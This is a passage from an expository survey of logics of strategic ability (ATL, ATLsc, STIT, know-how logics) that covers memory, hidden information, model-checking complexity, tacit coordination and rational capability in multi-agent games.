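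No algorithm can decide, for every ATLsc formula, whether it is true in some model. The labelling method does not solve this problem, because the formula it produces depends on the transitions of a given model. Laroussinie and Markey prove that the problem becomes decidable, though still non-elementary, if the agents take turns or if the number of actions available to them is limited. If strategies have to be memoryless, it is undecidable even when the agents take turns. A designer can therefore check a finite system against requirements in ATLsc, but has no general method for finding out whether the requirements are consistent, whereas ATL has methods for both.

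### Remembering strategies and observations

An agent that chooses a new strategy for an inner claim may also lose its memory of earlier events. Bulling and colleagues note that, in the standard semantics of ATL\* with perfect recall, the strategy for an inner claim depends only on what happens from that point on. They compare this with a "truly perfect recall" semantics, which evaluates the inner claim with the whole preceding history.

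They report that the two semantics agree for agents with full information, even if strategies persist. This is plausible because the present state already contains everything such agents need to know about the past. But with persistent strategies, the two agree only if a strategy already in force continues from where it was. In the standard semantics as Bulling and colleagues define it, the strategy starts again from the present state. An agent committed to "stay once, then go" would then stay a second time, making the second formula in the table false. Laroussinie and Markey avoid this problem in ATLsc by always applying strategies to the full history.

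The two semantics do differ when agents have hidden information. In a shell game, the shuffler puts a ball under one of two shells while the guesser watches, and then closes the shells. As the guesser picks a shell, the shuffler can secretly swap the shells. The guesser has no single strategy that guarantees a win against every shuffler. But for any strategy the shuffler commits to, the guesser has a winning strategy, because that strategy can depend on where the ball went and whether the shuffler will swap.

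Suppose the shuffler commits to never swapping. Under the standard semantics, the guesser cannot win once the shells are closed, because the two possible positions look the same and the guesser no longer remembers where the ball went. So the shuffler seems able to stop the guesser from winning just by closing the shells. Persistent strategies do not remove this oddity, but truly perfect recall does. To evaluate an inner claim sensibly in such games, we need to keep track of both the strategies and the observations.

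### Strategies in STIT logic

For a single step, the STIT version of "can" keeps "possibly" and "sees to it that" as separate operators, but they are harder to separate for strategies. An agent's choices at a moment do not overlap, so the actual history determines which choice the agent is making. But one history can belong to several strategies. In the junction game, "l at left, r at right" and "l at left, l at right" both allow the history that goes from start through left to goal. Only the first guarantees reaching goal whatever agent 2 does. The history alone therefore does not determine which strategy agent 1 is following, or whether agent 1 is strategically seeing to it that play reaches goal.

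Horty therefore fused the two operators into one, which Broersen and colleagues write as ◇ₛ[C scstit: φ]. It means "it is strategically possible that C sees to it that φ". The formula is true at a moment if C has a strategy such that φ is true at that moment on every history the strategy allows. This definition doesn't require identifying the strategy C is actually following. Horty defined the operator for individuals, and Broersen and colleagues extend it to groups by considering only the histories that every member's strategy allows.

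They translate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ as ◇ₛ[C scstit: Gφ], with any ability claims inside φ translated in the same way, and treat X and U similarly. They then prove that an ATL formula is true somewhere in some ATL model if and only if its translation is true somewhere in some STIT model, so ATL has the same laws as the corresponding part of strategic STIT logic. For one direction, they unfold the ATL model into a tree and show that each ATL strategy has a STIT counterpart that allows exactly the same courses of events. For the other, they show that the translations of the ATL axioms are valid in STIT and that the rules of inference preserve validity.

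Like the translation of Coalition Logic, this result needs discrete time and determinism. Determinism is a minor restriction if we can add nature as an agent. Discreteness is a more serious one, because Belnap and colleagues had deliberately left open whether time is discrete, dense or continuous. In dense time there is no next moment, so neither X nor the equations that reduce long-run ability to single steps can be applied. Broersen and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that computer scientists usually describe systems in discrete steps. This justifies it for models of computer systems but not for a general theory of agency.

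The translation also keeps ATL's revocable strategies, since an inner fused operator again requires only that some strategy exists. To express that an agent is following a strategy, we need to separate the two operators. According to Troquard and Walther, Horty saw two ways to do this. One is to consider all the strategies compatible with the actual history, and the other is to add a strategy to the parameters at which sentences are evaluated. Broersen takes the second approach in *CTL.STIT* (2010) and evaluates each sentence at a state, a history and a list of all agents' current strategies. ATL's "C can" then becomes "possibly, C strategically sees to it", with a separate truth clause for each part.

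Broersen wants to use this for conditional claims such as "if agent 1 keeps the communication channel running, then agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement", with an ordinary "if … then". But "can" still has its ATL meaning here, so agents 2 and 3 must be able to reach an agreement even if agent 1 shuts the channel down. Their ability doesn't depend on what agent 1 is currently doing. ATLsc handles the example better, because agent 1's strategy stays in force while agents 2 and 3 choose theirs.

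### Does ability require keeping to a plan?

Suppose an author could finish a book by writing a page a day, but abandons every plan within a week. Is the author able to finish the book? One answer is no, because a strategy guarantees a result only if the agent keeps following it, and this author does not. The other answer is yes, because ability depends only on the agent's options. The author has the option of writing a page each day, and so has the ability to finish the book but fails to use it.

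ATL and STIT follow the second answer. Broersen and colleagues describe choices in both frameworks as "objective possibilities", which do not depend on the agent's state of mind.

Still, the first answer is partly right. Suppose an agent changes strategy at every step, but always to one that would succeed from the present state. If the goal is to keep φ true forever, the agent succeeds, because the first move of any successful strategy leads only to states where φ is true and the agent can still maintain it. If the goal is to make φ true eventually, the agent may fail. At q₀, "stay once, then go" is a successful strategy for reaching q₁, but an agent who adopts it anew at every step stays at q₀ forever. Achieving φ therefore takes a kind of persistence that maintaining φ does not. But the agent needs this persistence to use the ability, not to have it, since the agent could go to q₁ at any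 step.

The second answer is less convincing if the author will be unable to write tomorrow, perhaps because of a compulsion. The model should then not include writing among tomorrow's actions, and in the corrected model the author lacks the ability to finish the book. A modeller could also treat the author today and the author tomorrow as two agents, if nothing the author does today affects tomorrow's choice. Together these two agents can finish the book, but the first cannot do so alone. The definition of ability is the same in all these models, but they differ in which future choices belong to the agent, and neither ATL nor STIT determines this.

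## Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

Agent 1 wins the junction game by choosing l at left and r at right, so agent 1 has to know which way agent 2 has gone. Now suppose that agent 1 cannot see agent 2's choice, so left and right look the same to it. The rest of the game is unchanged, and agent 1 can still recognise start, goal and fail.

At left, agent 1 has a winning action, since l leads to goal. Agent 1 also knows that it has one, because the only other state it considers possible is right, where r leads to goal. But neither action leads to goal from both states, so agent 1 does not know which one to choose. If we change the game so that both actions lead from right to fail, agent 1 still has a winning action at left, but no longer knows that it has one.

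Tao and Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge, Strategies, and Know-How*, use separate operators for these claims: S for having a suitable action, K for knowledge and H for know-how. At left, they have the following truth values:

| Claim about agent 1 | Formula | Choice visible | Choice hidden | Hidden, and right always leads to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a winning action | S₁goal | true | true | true |
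| It knows that it has one | K₁S₁goal | true | true | false |
| It knows of one action that it wins | H₁goal | true | false | false |

S₁goal means the same as ⟨1⟩goal. K₁S₁goal requires that, at every state agent 1 considers possible, some action leads to goal, though the action may differ between states. H₁goal requires a single action that leads to goal from all of those states. α-effectivity and β-effectivity also differ in the order of "some" and "every", but there "every" ranges over the other agents' possible moves instead of the states agent 1 considers possible.

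Kenny's card puzzle arises again when information is hidden. Suppose a person draws a card from a pack that has already been shuffled and spread face down on a table. For each card, some action is certain to draw it, so the person has the next-step ability to draw a red card, and even the ace of spades. Know-how gives the more natural answer that the person does not know how to draw a red card, because no place on the table holds one in every arrangement the person considers possible.

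### Uniform strategies

Bulling and Jamroga's *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* represents hidden information by adding a relation ∼ₐ to the model for each agent a. If q ∼ₐ q′, then a cannot tell the states q and q′ apart. The agent must have the same available actions in both states, because otherwise it could tell them apart by its options.

A memoryless strategy for an agent a is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that a cannot tell apart. A strategy with perfect recall is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories of the same length whose states look the same to a at every step. With perfect recall, a can count steps and remember everything it has observed.

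There are then two ways to define ability:

- Objectively, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at q if the members of C have uniform strategies that make γ true on every path they allow from q.
- Subjectively, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at q if the members of C have uniform strategies that make γ true on every path they allow from q, and also from every state that some member cannot tell apart from q.

Agents have objective ability if they could carry out a strategy that works, even if they cannot tell that it works. Bulling and Jamroga give the examples of a cleaning robot that runs its manufacturer's program and a student who follows a supervisor's hint. Subjective ability requires that the agents can identify the strategy themselves. At left, "always l" is a uniform strategy that leads to goal, so agent 1 has the objective ability to reach goal, but it lacks the subjective ability. At start, agent 1 has neither, since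 "always l" fails if agent 2 goes right and "always r" fails if agent 2 goes left. Perfect recall would not help, because the history from start to left looks the same to agent 1 as the history from start to right.

In Bulling and Jamroga's version of the carriage example, robot 1 sees only the colour of the track, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 sees only the texture, which is the same at 0 and 1. Because robot 1 can't tell 0 from 2, its earlier strategy for avoiding position 1, waiting at 0 and pushing at 2, is not uniform. If the carriage starts at 0, robot 1 can still keep it from reaching 2 by pushing at 0 and 2 and waiting at 1. But robot 1 has this ability only objectively, because as far as it knows the carriage may already be at 2.

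Bulling and Jamroga also write that the two robots need memory to bring the carriage to position 1 and hold it there, but in their model memoryless strategies are enough. Robot 1 pushes until it sees the colour of position 1 and then waits, while robot 2 always waits. Both strategies are uniform, and they work from every position.

### Why single steps no longer add up

With full information, the recursion for reaching goal first added left and right, then start. Both steps still look correct when agent 2's choice is hidden. Whether ⟨1⟩goal is true depends only on the actual state, so ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩goal is still true at start. But the resulting strategy prescribes l at left and r at right, so it is not uniform.

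In *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga give two reasons why the recursion fails. A choice at one state also fixes the choice at every state that looks the same, so we cannot choose actions one state at a time. Agents can also learn and forget during play, so they may be able to identify a strategy as winning at one point but not at another.

The fixpoint equation for "eventually" combines two laws, which we can call joining and splitting:

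- Joining: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp. A good first move and good continuations combine into one strategy.
- Splitting: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp → (p ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp). A strategy that reaches p consists of a first move and good continuations.

Joining fails for objective ability. In the hidden junction game, agent 1 has the objective ability to reach goal from left and from right, and play must move from start to one of them, but agent 1 lacks this ability at start, with or without memory. Splitting holds because a strategy that succeeds from one state also succeeds from whatever state it leads to next, even if the agent cannot tell.

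For subjective ability, the hidden junction game is no longer a counterexample to joining, because agent 1 lacks the subjective ability at left and right too. In Bulling and Jamroga's counterexample, a man in a shooting gallery knows that a rubber duck is in one of two closed cells. He can shoot at either cell or look inside, but if he looks, the cells close again before he can shoot. Looking is a first move that leads to a subjective ability to hit the duck, because he then knows which cell to shoot at. But with a memoryless strategy he cannot look the first time he faces the closed cells and shoot the second time. With perfect recall he can. Joining holds for any single agent with subjective ability and perfect recall, because the agent can make the first move and then follow a continuation that suits what it has observed.

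Splitting fails for subjective ability, with or without memory. Suppose we add a state called sign to the hidden junction game. Agent 1 can recognise sign, and play always moves from it to left. At sign, agent 1 knows that l will be the correct choice, so it has the subjective ability to reach goal. At left, it lacks this ability, because it cannot distinguish left from right and the truth clause requires its strategy to work from both. This result is hard to accept with perfect recall, because agent 1 would remember passing through sign. It arises because the inner claim is evaluated without agent 1's earlier observations, as in the shell game.

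Nesting can therefore overstate or understate an agent's ability. The objective version of ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩goal is true at start although agent 1 has no strategy it can carry out, and the subjective version is false at sign although agent 1 knows a winning strategy.

For one agent with perfect recall, the recursion still works if we apply it to sets of states that the agent considers possible. From {start}, agent 1's information always changes to {left, right}, and neither action leads from there to {goal}, so we never add {start}. Single steps still determine long-run ability in this case, but they now connect these sets, and there can be exponentially more sets than states of the game.

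### Which laws survive

The table shows which laws hold under each combination of information and memory. With full information, memory makes no difference to them.

| Law | Full information | Objective, memoryless | Objective, perfect recall | Subjective, memoryless | Subjective, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Splitting | holds | holds | holds | fails | fails |
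| If p can stay true forever, all agents together can keep it true forever | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails |

The last law fails for subjective ability because an agent may be unable to rule out that p is already false. For objective ability without memory, Bulling and Jamroga give the example of an absent-minded husband. His wife will be angry if he does not kiss her in the morning and suspicious if he kisses her twice. He is the only agent, and the situations before and after the first kiss look the same to him. Kissing her exactly once would avoid both outcomes, but a memoryless strategy makes him kiss her every time or never.

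The husband example also shows that joining can fail for objective ability with only one agent. Suppose the morning ends well once he has kissed his wife and then refrained. After the kiss, "never kiss" is a successful strategy, and he can get to that point by kissing her, but no memoryless uniform strategy has him kiss her and then refrain. This contradicts Bulling and Jamroga's remark that joining is valid for objective memoryless ability in models with a single agent. The remark would be correct for perfect recall.

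They also compare the complete sets of valid formulas. In ATL, every law that holds for memoryless agents with hidden information also holds with perfect recall, and every law that holds for agents with hidden information also holds with full information. None of the converses is true. Adding memory never destroys a law because each state of a model can include the whole history, so perfect recall amounts to memoryless play in models of a special kind. The proof is straightforward for full information but takes up much of the paper for subjective ability, because evaluating inner claims discards observations.

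Objective and subjective ability each obey laws that the other does not. In ATL\*, the same is true of ability for memoryless agents with full information and ability for agents with perfect recall but hidden information. For example, if all agents together can reach a state where p is true and from which they can reach a state where q is true, then with perfect recall they can objectively visit both. Memoryless agents may be unable to do this even with full information, as in the game with the states middle, a and b.

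### What a group has to know

For a coalition, "knowing a winning strategy" can mean at least three things, which differ in the states from which the joint strategy has to succeed:

| The coalition's knowledge | States from which the strategy must succeed |
|---|---|
| The members know it if they pool their information | those that no member can rule out |
| Every member knows it | those that at least one member cannot rule out |
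| It is common knowledge | those connected to the actual state by a chain in which some member cannot tell each state from the next |

Tao and Naumov define a coalition's know-how using its members' pooled knowledge. In one example, Alice, Bob and Cathy each choose 0 or 1. In state u, p becomes true if the sum is at most 1, and in state v, if it is at least 2. Alice and Bob can always guarantee p, by both choosing 0 in u or both choosing 1 in v, but only Cathy can tell the states apart. So Alice and Bob do not know how to make p true, but all three together do. Tao and Naumov also have an operator for what one coalition knows about another's options. Cathy knows how Alice and Bob can achieve p, just as agent 2 knows at left how agent 1 can reach goal.

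Pooled know-how is of little use if the agents who have to act do not receive the information. Alice's strategy in this example is not uniform unless Cathy tells her something. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study an extreme case in which one agent can act but knows nothing about the state of the game, while the other knows the state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They prove that the two can never have common knowledge of the state, even though their pooled information determines it.

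Bulling and Jamroga's subjective ability requires every member of a coalition to know the strategy, so, oddly, adding a member can remove an ability. Suppose Ann knows how to open a safe, and Ben, whose help is not needed, thinks the lock may be jammed. Ann alone has the subjective ability to open it, but Ann and Ben together do not, because Ben cannot rule out a state where every strategy fails. Pooled know-how avoids this because a new member can only add information.

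Tao and Naumov ask whether common know-how obeys the counterpart of superadditivity, and the same example shows that it does not. Ann on her own has common know-how to open the safe, and Ben trivially knows how to ensure that if the safe is open, it is open, but Ann and Ben together do not have common know-how to open it.

Requiring every member to know a winning strategy can also be too weak. Suppose a dealer shows Alice a colour, red or blue, and Bob a shape, square or circle. Alice and Bob then each press one of two buttons. They win if they press the same button, except when the dealer shows blue and square, in which case they must press different buttons. No pair of uniform strategies wins in all four cases, although for any three cases some pair does.

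If the dealer shows red and square, Alice considers red with square and red with circle possible, while Bob considers red with square and blue with square possible. These are only three cases in total, so they have a pair of strategies that both know will win. They have such a pair whatever the dealer shows, but a pair that wins after one deal may lose after another, and Alice does not know which cases Bob considers possible. By the definition, they can always win after the deal, yet they have no winning strategy before it. Joining therefore fails for coalitions even with subjective ability and perfect recall. The players do not have common knowledge of a winning strategy after any deal, because all four cases are connected by a chain in which each link joins two cases that Alice or Bob cannot tell apart.

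But common knowledge can be hard to achieve. Tao and Naumov describe two people who try to arrange a date at six o'clock by exchanging messages. One knows the time, then the other knows that the first knows, and so on, but no number of messages makes the time common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge if a third person announces the time to both at once. Even with common knowledge, a group that has several winning joint strategies may fail to coordinate, since its members may choose parts of different ones.

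### Logics of knowing how

Tao and Naumov's logic for single steps combines know-how (H), strategic ability (S) and pooled knowledge (K). Know-how obeys superadditivity, and H_Cφ implies S_Cφ. A coalition always knows whether it knows how to achieve φ. Another axiom connects the three operators: if C knows how to make "if φ, then ψ" true, and knows that φ is bound to be true next, then C knows how to make ψ true. K_C S_Cφ → H_Cφ is not a law, because a coalition can know that it has a suitable action without knowing which one it is.

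An agent can also know how to achieve φ without knowing afterwards that it has succeeded, if the resulting state looks the same to it as one where φ is false. An agent with perfect recall remembers what it knew and did, so it will know that it has succeeded. With perfect recall, knowing how to achieve φ therefore implies knowing how to come to know φ.

Tao and Naumov present a single-agent logic by Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang for goals that take several steps. One of its axioms is HHφ → Hφ, which means that an agent who knows how to reach a position where it knows how to achieve φ already knows how to achieve φ. This axiom corresponds to joining, which also holds for single agents with subjective ability and perfect recall. Tao and Naumov's own logic for maintaining φ has the reverse implication, H_Cφ → H_C H_Cφ, because a coalition that maintains φ must remain able to maintain it.

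Yanjing Wang's logic has an operator H(φ, ψ), which means that one fixed plan leads to ψ from every state where φ is true. If we consider only agent 1's choice at left and right, H(left, goal) and H(right, goal) are true, but H(left ∨ right, goal) is false. Plans can be joined in sequence, so H(φ, ψ) and H(ψ, χ) imply H(φ, χ). But the agent cannot adapt to what it sees along the way, so the operator does not cover know-how that depends on looking first. A later version by Li and Wang adds a condition that must remain true at the intermediate steps.

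All these logics name actions in their models, so we can ask whether an agent does the same thing in two different states. In ordinary STIT logic, a choice at left and a choice at right are never the same, because different histories pass through the two moments, and the model does not record when both are instances of choosing l. Horty and Pacuit's labelled STIT therefore adds types of action. Their operator [a kstit: φ] is true if, at every moment that a cannot tell apart from the present one, the type of action a is now performing results in φ. "Agent 1 knows how to reach goal next" is written ◇[1 kstit: X goal], which is false at left in the hidden junction game.

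Another approach does without labels and lets an agent's uncertainty apply to pairs of a moment and a history. If agents know what they are doing, the three claims from the beginning then have the following forms:

- ◇[1 cstit: X goal]: agent 1 can see to it that goal is true next.
- K₁◇[1 cstit: X goal]: agent 1 knows that it can see to this.
- K₁◇K₁[1 cstit: X goal]: agent 1 knows that it can knowingly see to this.

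In this approach, the uncertainty relation still has to specify which actions are alike. It links the histories where agent 1 chooses l at left to those where the agent chooses l at right.

Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* instead evaluates formulas at sets of states. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F goal is true at the set {left, right} only if a single strategy succeeds from both states. Ordinary knowledge requires the formula to be true at each state separately, while "constructive" knowledge requires it to be true at the whole set. The language can therefore express both that an agent knows it has a strategy and that it knows which one.

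In all these logics, know-how means knowing which action or strategy works. It does not include skill, because the model specifies what an agent can do by listing its actions. Kenny's hopeless darts player knows that hitting the bull requires aiming at it, but lacks the skill to hit it reliably.

### Checking abilities under hidden information

Without the recursion, we need another way to check whether a coalition has an ability. For memoryless strategies, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga describe a procedure that guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the actions it rules out and checks whether every remaining path satisfies the condition. Model checking then becomes Δ₂ᴾ-complete for ATL and remains PSPACE-complete for ATL\* with memoryless strategies.

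For objective ability, single steps remain easy because only the action at the actual state matters. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga originally extended this result to subjective ability, but according to an erratum, it holds only for coalitions of at most two members, and the problem is NP-hard for larger ones. In a coalition of two, once we fix what both members do at the actual state, we can settle their choices elsewhere one at a time. With three members, the choices of two of them may still constrain each other at states that only the third considers possible.

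These figures apply to models that list every state, but in practice designers usually describe a model much more briefly using variables. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, determined the complexity of model checking for such descriptions with memoryless uniform strategies. Several results involve NEXP, the class of problems that we can solve in exponential time by guessing a solution and checking it. P^NEXP is the class of problems that we can solve in polynomial time if each call to a solver for NEXP problems counts as one step.

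| Logic and notion of ability | Every state listed | Succinct description |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, full information | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Coalition Logic, objective | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Coalition Logic, subjective | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, full information | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| ATL, objective or subjective | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |

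The two entries for full information and succinct descriptions come from earlier work on a similar modelling language. For a single step, hidden information does not make it harder to check whether a coalition has a suitable joint action. But checking whether the coalition knows of one is as hard as checking any long-run ability in ATL. Even when the description is short, a member may be unable to tell exponentially many states apart, and the strategy must work in all of them.

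He and colleagues also correct an earlier result by Huang, Chen and Su, who had placed ATL and ATL\* with succinct descriptions in NEXP. The earlier hardness proof used a formula about a single step, which requires only PSPACE. The upper-bound proof switched between "there is" and "for all" many times, which a NEXP procedure cannot do.

Model checking for ATL is undecidable when agents have perfect recall but cannot observe the whole state. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga still listed this as a conjecture in their survey, and Dima and Tiplea proved it in 2011. The difficulty comes from coalitions whose members observe different things. For a single agent, the recursion over sets of possible states decides the problem.

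Tools therefore have to approximate. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that add "unknown" as a third truth value. One method replaces perfect recall with bounded recall, so that agents remember only a limited part of the history. If a coalition has a winning strategy with limited memory, it also has one with perfect recall. If it has none with limited memory, it might still have one with more.

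Assuming full information gives a test in the other direction, because a coalition that would fail even if its members knew the state will also fail if they don't. Neither test settles whether agent 1 can reach goal from start in the hidden junction game, because agent 1 would succeed with full information but has no winning memoryless uniform strategy. We can see that no amount of memory would help in this small game, but no algorithm can decide every such case.

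## What a coalition's ability assumes about members and outsiders

In Coalition Logic and ATL, a coalition has an ability whenever a suitable joint action or strategy exists. The definition assumes that the members will all choose their parts of the same joint strategy. It also allows outsiders to do anything, even harm themselves.

A simple game casts doubt on the assumption about members. Two agents pick A or B at the same time, and they win if they pick the same letter. The formula ⟨1,2⟩win is true, because both could pick A. But if the agents cannot communicate, one may pick A and the other B.

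Even common knowledge of a winning joint strategy may not be enough for agents to coordinate if there are several such strategies. For example, two agents may both know that they win if they both pick A or both pick B, but neither knows which the other will pick.

### Acting together without communication

Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017), gives the example of two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking at the same time. They cannot communicate and have not agreed when to attack, so they might win by luck but cannot enforce a victory. The economist John Harsanyi called games without communication "tacit" and games where players can communicate freely "vocal". Hawke argues that Coalition Logic and ATL in effect treat every coalition as playing a vocal game.

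Hawke adds an operator ((C))φ for what a coalition can guarantee without communicating. Hawke assumes that the members share the goal φ and that this is common knowledge. Each member is also assumed to choose an action that guarantees φ if there is one, and to avoid actions certain to prevent φ. In a game with two agents, an action is viable if it leads to φ in combination with at least one of the other agent's actions. The formula ((1,2))φ is true if ⟨1,2⟩φ is true and one of the agents has an action that leads to φ whichever viable action the other chooses.

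| The agents win if | ⟨1,2⟩win | ((1,2))win | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| they pick the same letter | true | false | both letters are viable, and neither is safe |
| at least one picks A | true | true | A always wins |
| both pick A | true | true | B always loses, so neither agent picks it |

Tacit ability is not monotonic. Without communication, two agents can guarantee that both pick A but not that they pick the same letter, even though the first outcome implies the second. This is because each agent can work out which letter to choose from the shared goal "both pick A", but not from the goal "pick the same letter".

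Superadditivity fails too. Let p be "agent 1 picks A or agent 2 picks B", and let q be "agent 1 picks B or agent 2 picks A". Agent 1 can guarantee p by picking A, and agent 2 can guarantee q by picking A. But p ∧ q is true only if both agents pick the same letter, which they cannot guarantee without communicating. Agent 1 could also guarantee q by picking B, and agent 2 could guarantee p by picking B, so neither knows which half of the goal the other will guarantee.

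Hawke also proves that Coalition Logic cannot express tacit ability. The game where both agents must pick A to win can be changed by adding a letter C, so that two Cs also win. In both games, either agent can force a loss by picking B, neither can force a win alone, and together they can force either result. Coalition Logic therefore cannot distinguish the two games. But the agents have the tacit ability to win only in the first, because the second gives them two ways to win and they may choose different ones.

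In practice, many people would pick A in the original game because it comes first in the alphabet. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such "focal points" help people coordinate. Hawke sets them aside, but *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) concludes that drawing the boundary between rationality and convention is "highly nontrivial". That paper looks for principles that every rational player should follow in games where all players win or lose together.

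### Discarding inferior strategies

Members of a coalition may be able to coordinate by working out which strategies the others would never use. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), define joint ability by a procedure of this kind:

1. Each agent starts with all the strategies that it would know how to carry out.
2. An agent discards a strategy s if it still has a better one, t. This means that the agent believes that t works with all the remaining strategies of the others with which s works, but does not believe the reverse.
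3. The agents repeat step 2 without limit, each time considering only the strategies that the others have kept.
4. The agents are jointly able to achieve the goal if every combination of the strategies that survive is successful.

Game theorists call a similar procedure iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. Here all the surviving combinations must succeed, whereas ATL requires only one successful combination.

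Three of their examples reduce to the following game. A light is on or off. P knows which, and Q does not, but Q knows that P knows. P first presses a button or refrains. Q sees what P did, and then also presses or refrains. The table gives three possible goals.

| Goal | If the light is on | If the light is off | Jointly able? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | P presses and Q refrains | P refrains and Q presses | yes |
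| Looser | Q refrains | Q presses | no |
| Loosest | Q refrains | Q presses, or both refrain | yes |

With the strict goal, P has only one sensible action in each case, and Q does the opposite of what P did, so P's action works as a signal.

With the looser goal, P may do anything, so P could press to signal "on" or press to signal "off". Q has a suitable response to either code but does not know which one P is using. Both codes survive the procedure and are incompatible, so the agents are not jointly able to achieve the goal.

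The loosest goal gives P a reason to prefer one code. If the light is off, P can guarantee success by refraining, whatever Q does, while pressing would succeed only if Q also pressed. P therefore rules out pressing when the light is off, so Q can infer from a press that the light is on. Q can then safely refrain in every case. As the goal becomes easier to satisfy, the agents lose the ability to achieve it and then regain it.

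The result for the strict goal requires Q to know that P knows about the light. A true belief is not enough, because Q might be right that P has a correct belief about the light but wrong about what P believes.

Repeated elimination assumes more reasoning than Hawke's operator does. Suppose that two agents each pick 1, 2 or 3 at the same time, and win if they pick two 1s, a 1 and a 2, or a 2 and a 3. Each number wins or loses depending on what the other agent picks, so the agents lack tacit ability in Hawke's sense. But 1 is better than 3, because 3 wins only if the other agent picks 2, while 1 wins if the other picks 1 or 2. Once both agents have discarded 3, 1 is also better than 2, because 2 now wins only if the other picks 1, while 1 still wins with either number. So both pick 1 and win. Whether they have the ability to win therefore depends on how much reasoning they can expect from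 each other.

Neither account restricts outsiders. Ghaderi and colleagues let them keep all their strategies. Hawke tentatively suggests that, when there are outsiders, members should consider only actions that belong to some joint action certain to succeed against those outsiders.

### Does ability require a guarantee?

In everyday speech, we often say that people can do things that someone else, or bad luck, could prevent. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) gives the example of Jones, a skilled golfer with an easy shot. It makes sense to say that Jones is able to make the shot, even though he might miss if he tries.

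They also object that analyses like Brown's, on which "can" means that some action guarantees the result, give the wrong meaning to "cannot but". In English, "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that Ginger will eat one whatever she tries to do, and nobody can be compelled both to do something and not to do it. On these analyses, "agent 1 cannot but match the coins" should mean that agent 1 has no action that guarantees a mismatch. In matching pennies, agent 1 has no action that guarantees a match and none that guarantees a mismatch, so the analyses imply that agent 1 both "cannot but" match the coins and "cannot but" mismatch them.

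Their own analysis, mentioned earlier, considers what a person would do by trying a practically available action. Roughly, an action is practically available if the person could reasonably decide on it with the goal in mind, which normally requires knowing that it is a way to achieve the goal. They offer this as a guide rather than a strict definition, and accept that what is reasonable may depend on what the person is able to do.

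Suppose a plane is going down and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot. Lizzie can press any button but does not know which one works, so she should not answer "I can!" when the crew asks who can turn it on. An observer who knows it is the seventh might still say that Lizzie can do it, since she only has to press that button. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore distinguish a subjective from an objective sense of "can", much as logicians do for uniform strategies.

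In the objective sense, a person can also be able to do something and yet fail at it. If a gust of wind carries Jones's ball off course, he was still able to make the shot if he would have made it by aiming to the right of a certain tree. Other claims are about what someone can do in general. The basketball player Stephen Curry can make a three-point shot in this general sense if he is able to make it in a large enough share of normal situations, and for a hard shot half may be enough.

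Mandelkern and colleagues still describe ability as a "hypothetical guarantee", but their guarantee depends on what would happen if the agent tried, not on everything that could happen. Suppose France knows that the other members of the early European Council would vote for its proposal. Then France can pass the proposal in Mandelkern and colleagues' sense, but not in the sense of Coalition Logic, because the others could still vote against it.

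Logicians can reply that they are studying a different sense of ability, but they then concede that ⟨C⟩φ does not translate the everyday "can". Hawke notes that the logical tradition deliberately focuses on a strong sense of ability, which some call power or forcing and which is close to having a winning strategy. This is the right notion for checking whether a system will remain safe when other components misbehave.

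Even for the study of power, it may be too cautious to assume that outsiders might do anything at all. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) describes two cars at an intersection. At each step, each car can move or wait, and they crash if they move at the same time. Each car prefers getting across to waiting forever, and prefers waiting forever to crashing. In ATL, car 1 has no strategy that guarantees getting across, because car 2 might move at the same time.

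### Limiting agents to undominated strategies

Li and colleagues add preferences to concurrent game structures. At each state, every agent ranks all the infinite courses of events that can follow. One strategy dominates another if, whatever strategies the others follow, the agent strictly prefers the result of the first to the result of the second. This condition is stricter than the one Ghaderi and colleagues use, so it excludes fewer strategies, and no agent has to reason about what the others will do.

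The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗGφ means that C has a joint strategy that keeps φ true at every later step and in which no member's strategy is dominated. X and U have corresponding operators. Car 1 has the rational capability to avoid a crash at the next step, since it can wait. Once car 2 has crossed, car 1 can still wait forever, but it no longer has the rational capability to do so, because moving is now certain to have a better result.

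These operators keep both original assumptions. Only members must avoid dominated strategies, while outsiders may still do anything, so a coalition never has more rational capabilities than ordinary ones. The operators also don't help members coordinate. If both agents in the game with letters A and B want to win, neither letter is dominated, so together they have the rational capability to win even though they may still pick different letters. Li and colleagues contrast their approach with the earlier ATL with plausibility, in which the modeller specifies a set of rational strategy profiles and agents can play only those. That logic can also restrict outsiders, but it does not derive the restriction from anyone's preferences.

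Li and colleagues give a complete axiom system for single-step rational capability. N-maximality fails because a result may be possible only if someone chooses a dominated strategy.

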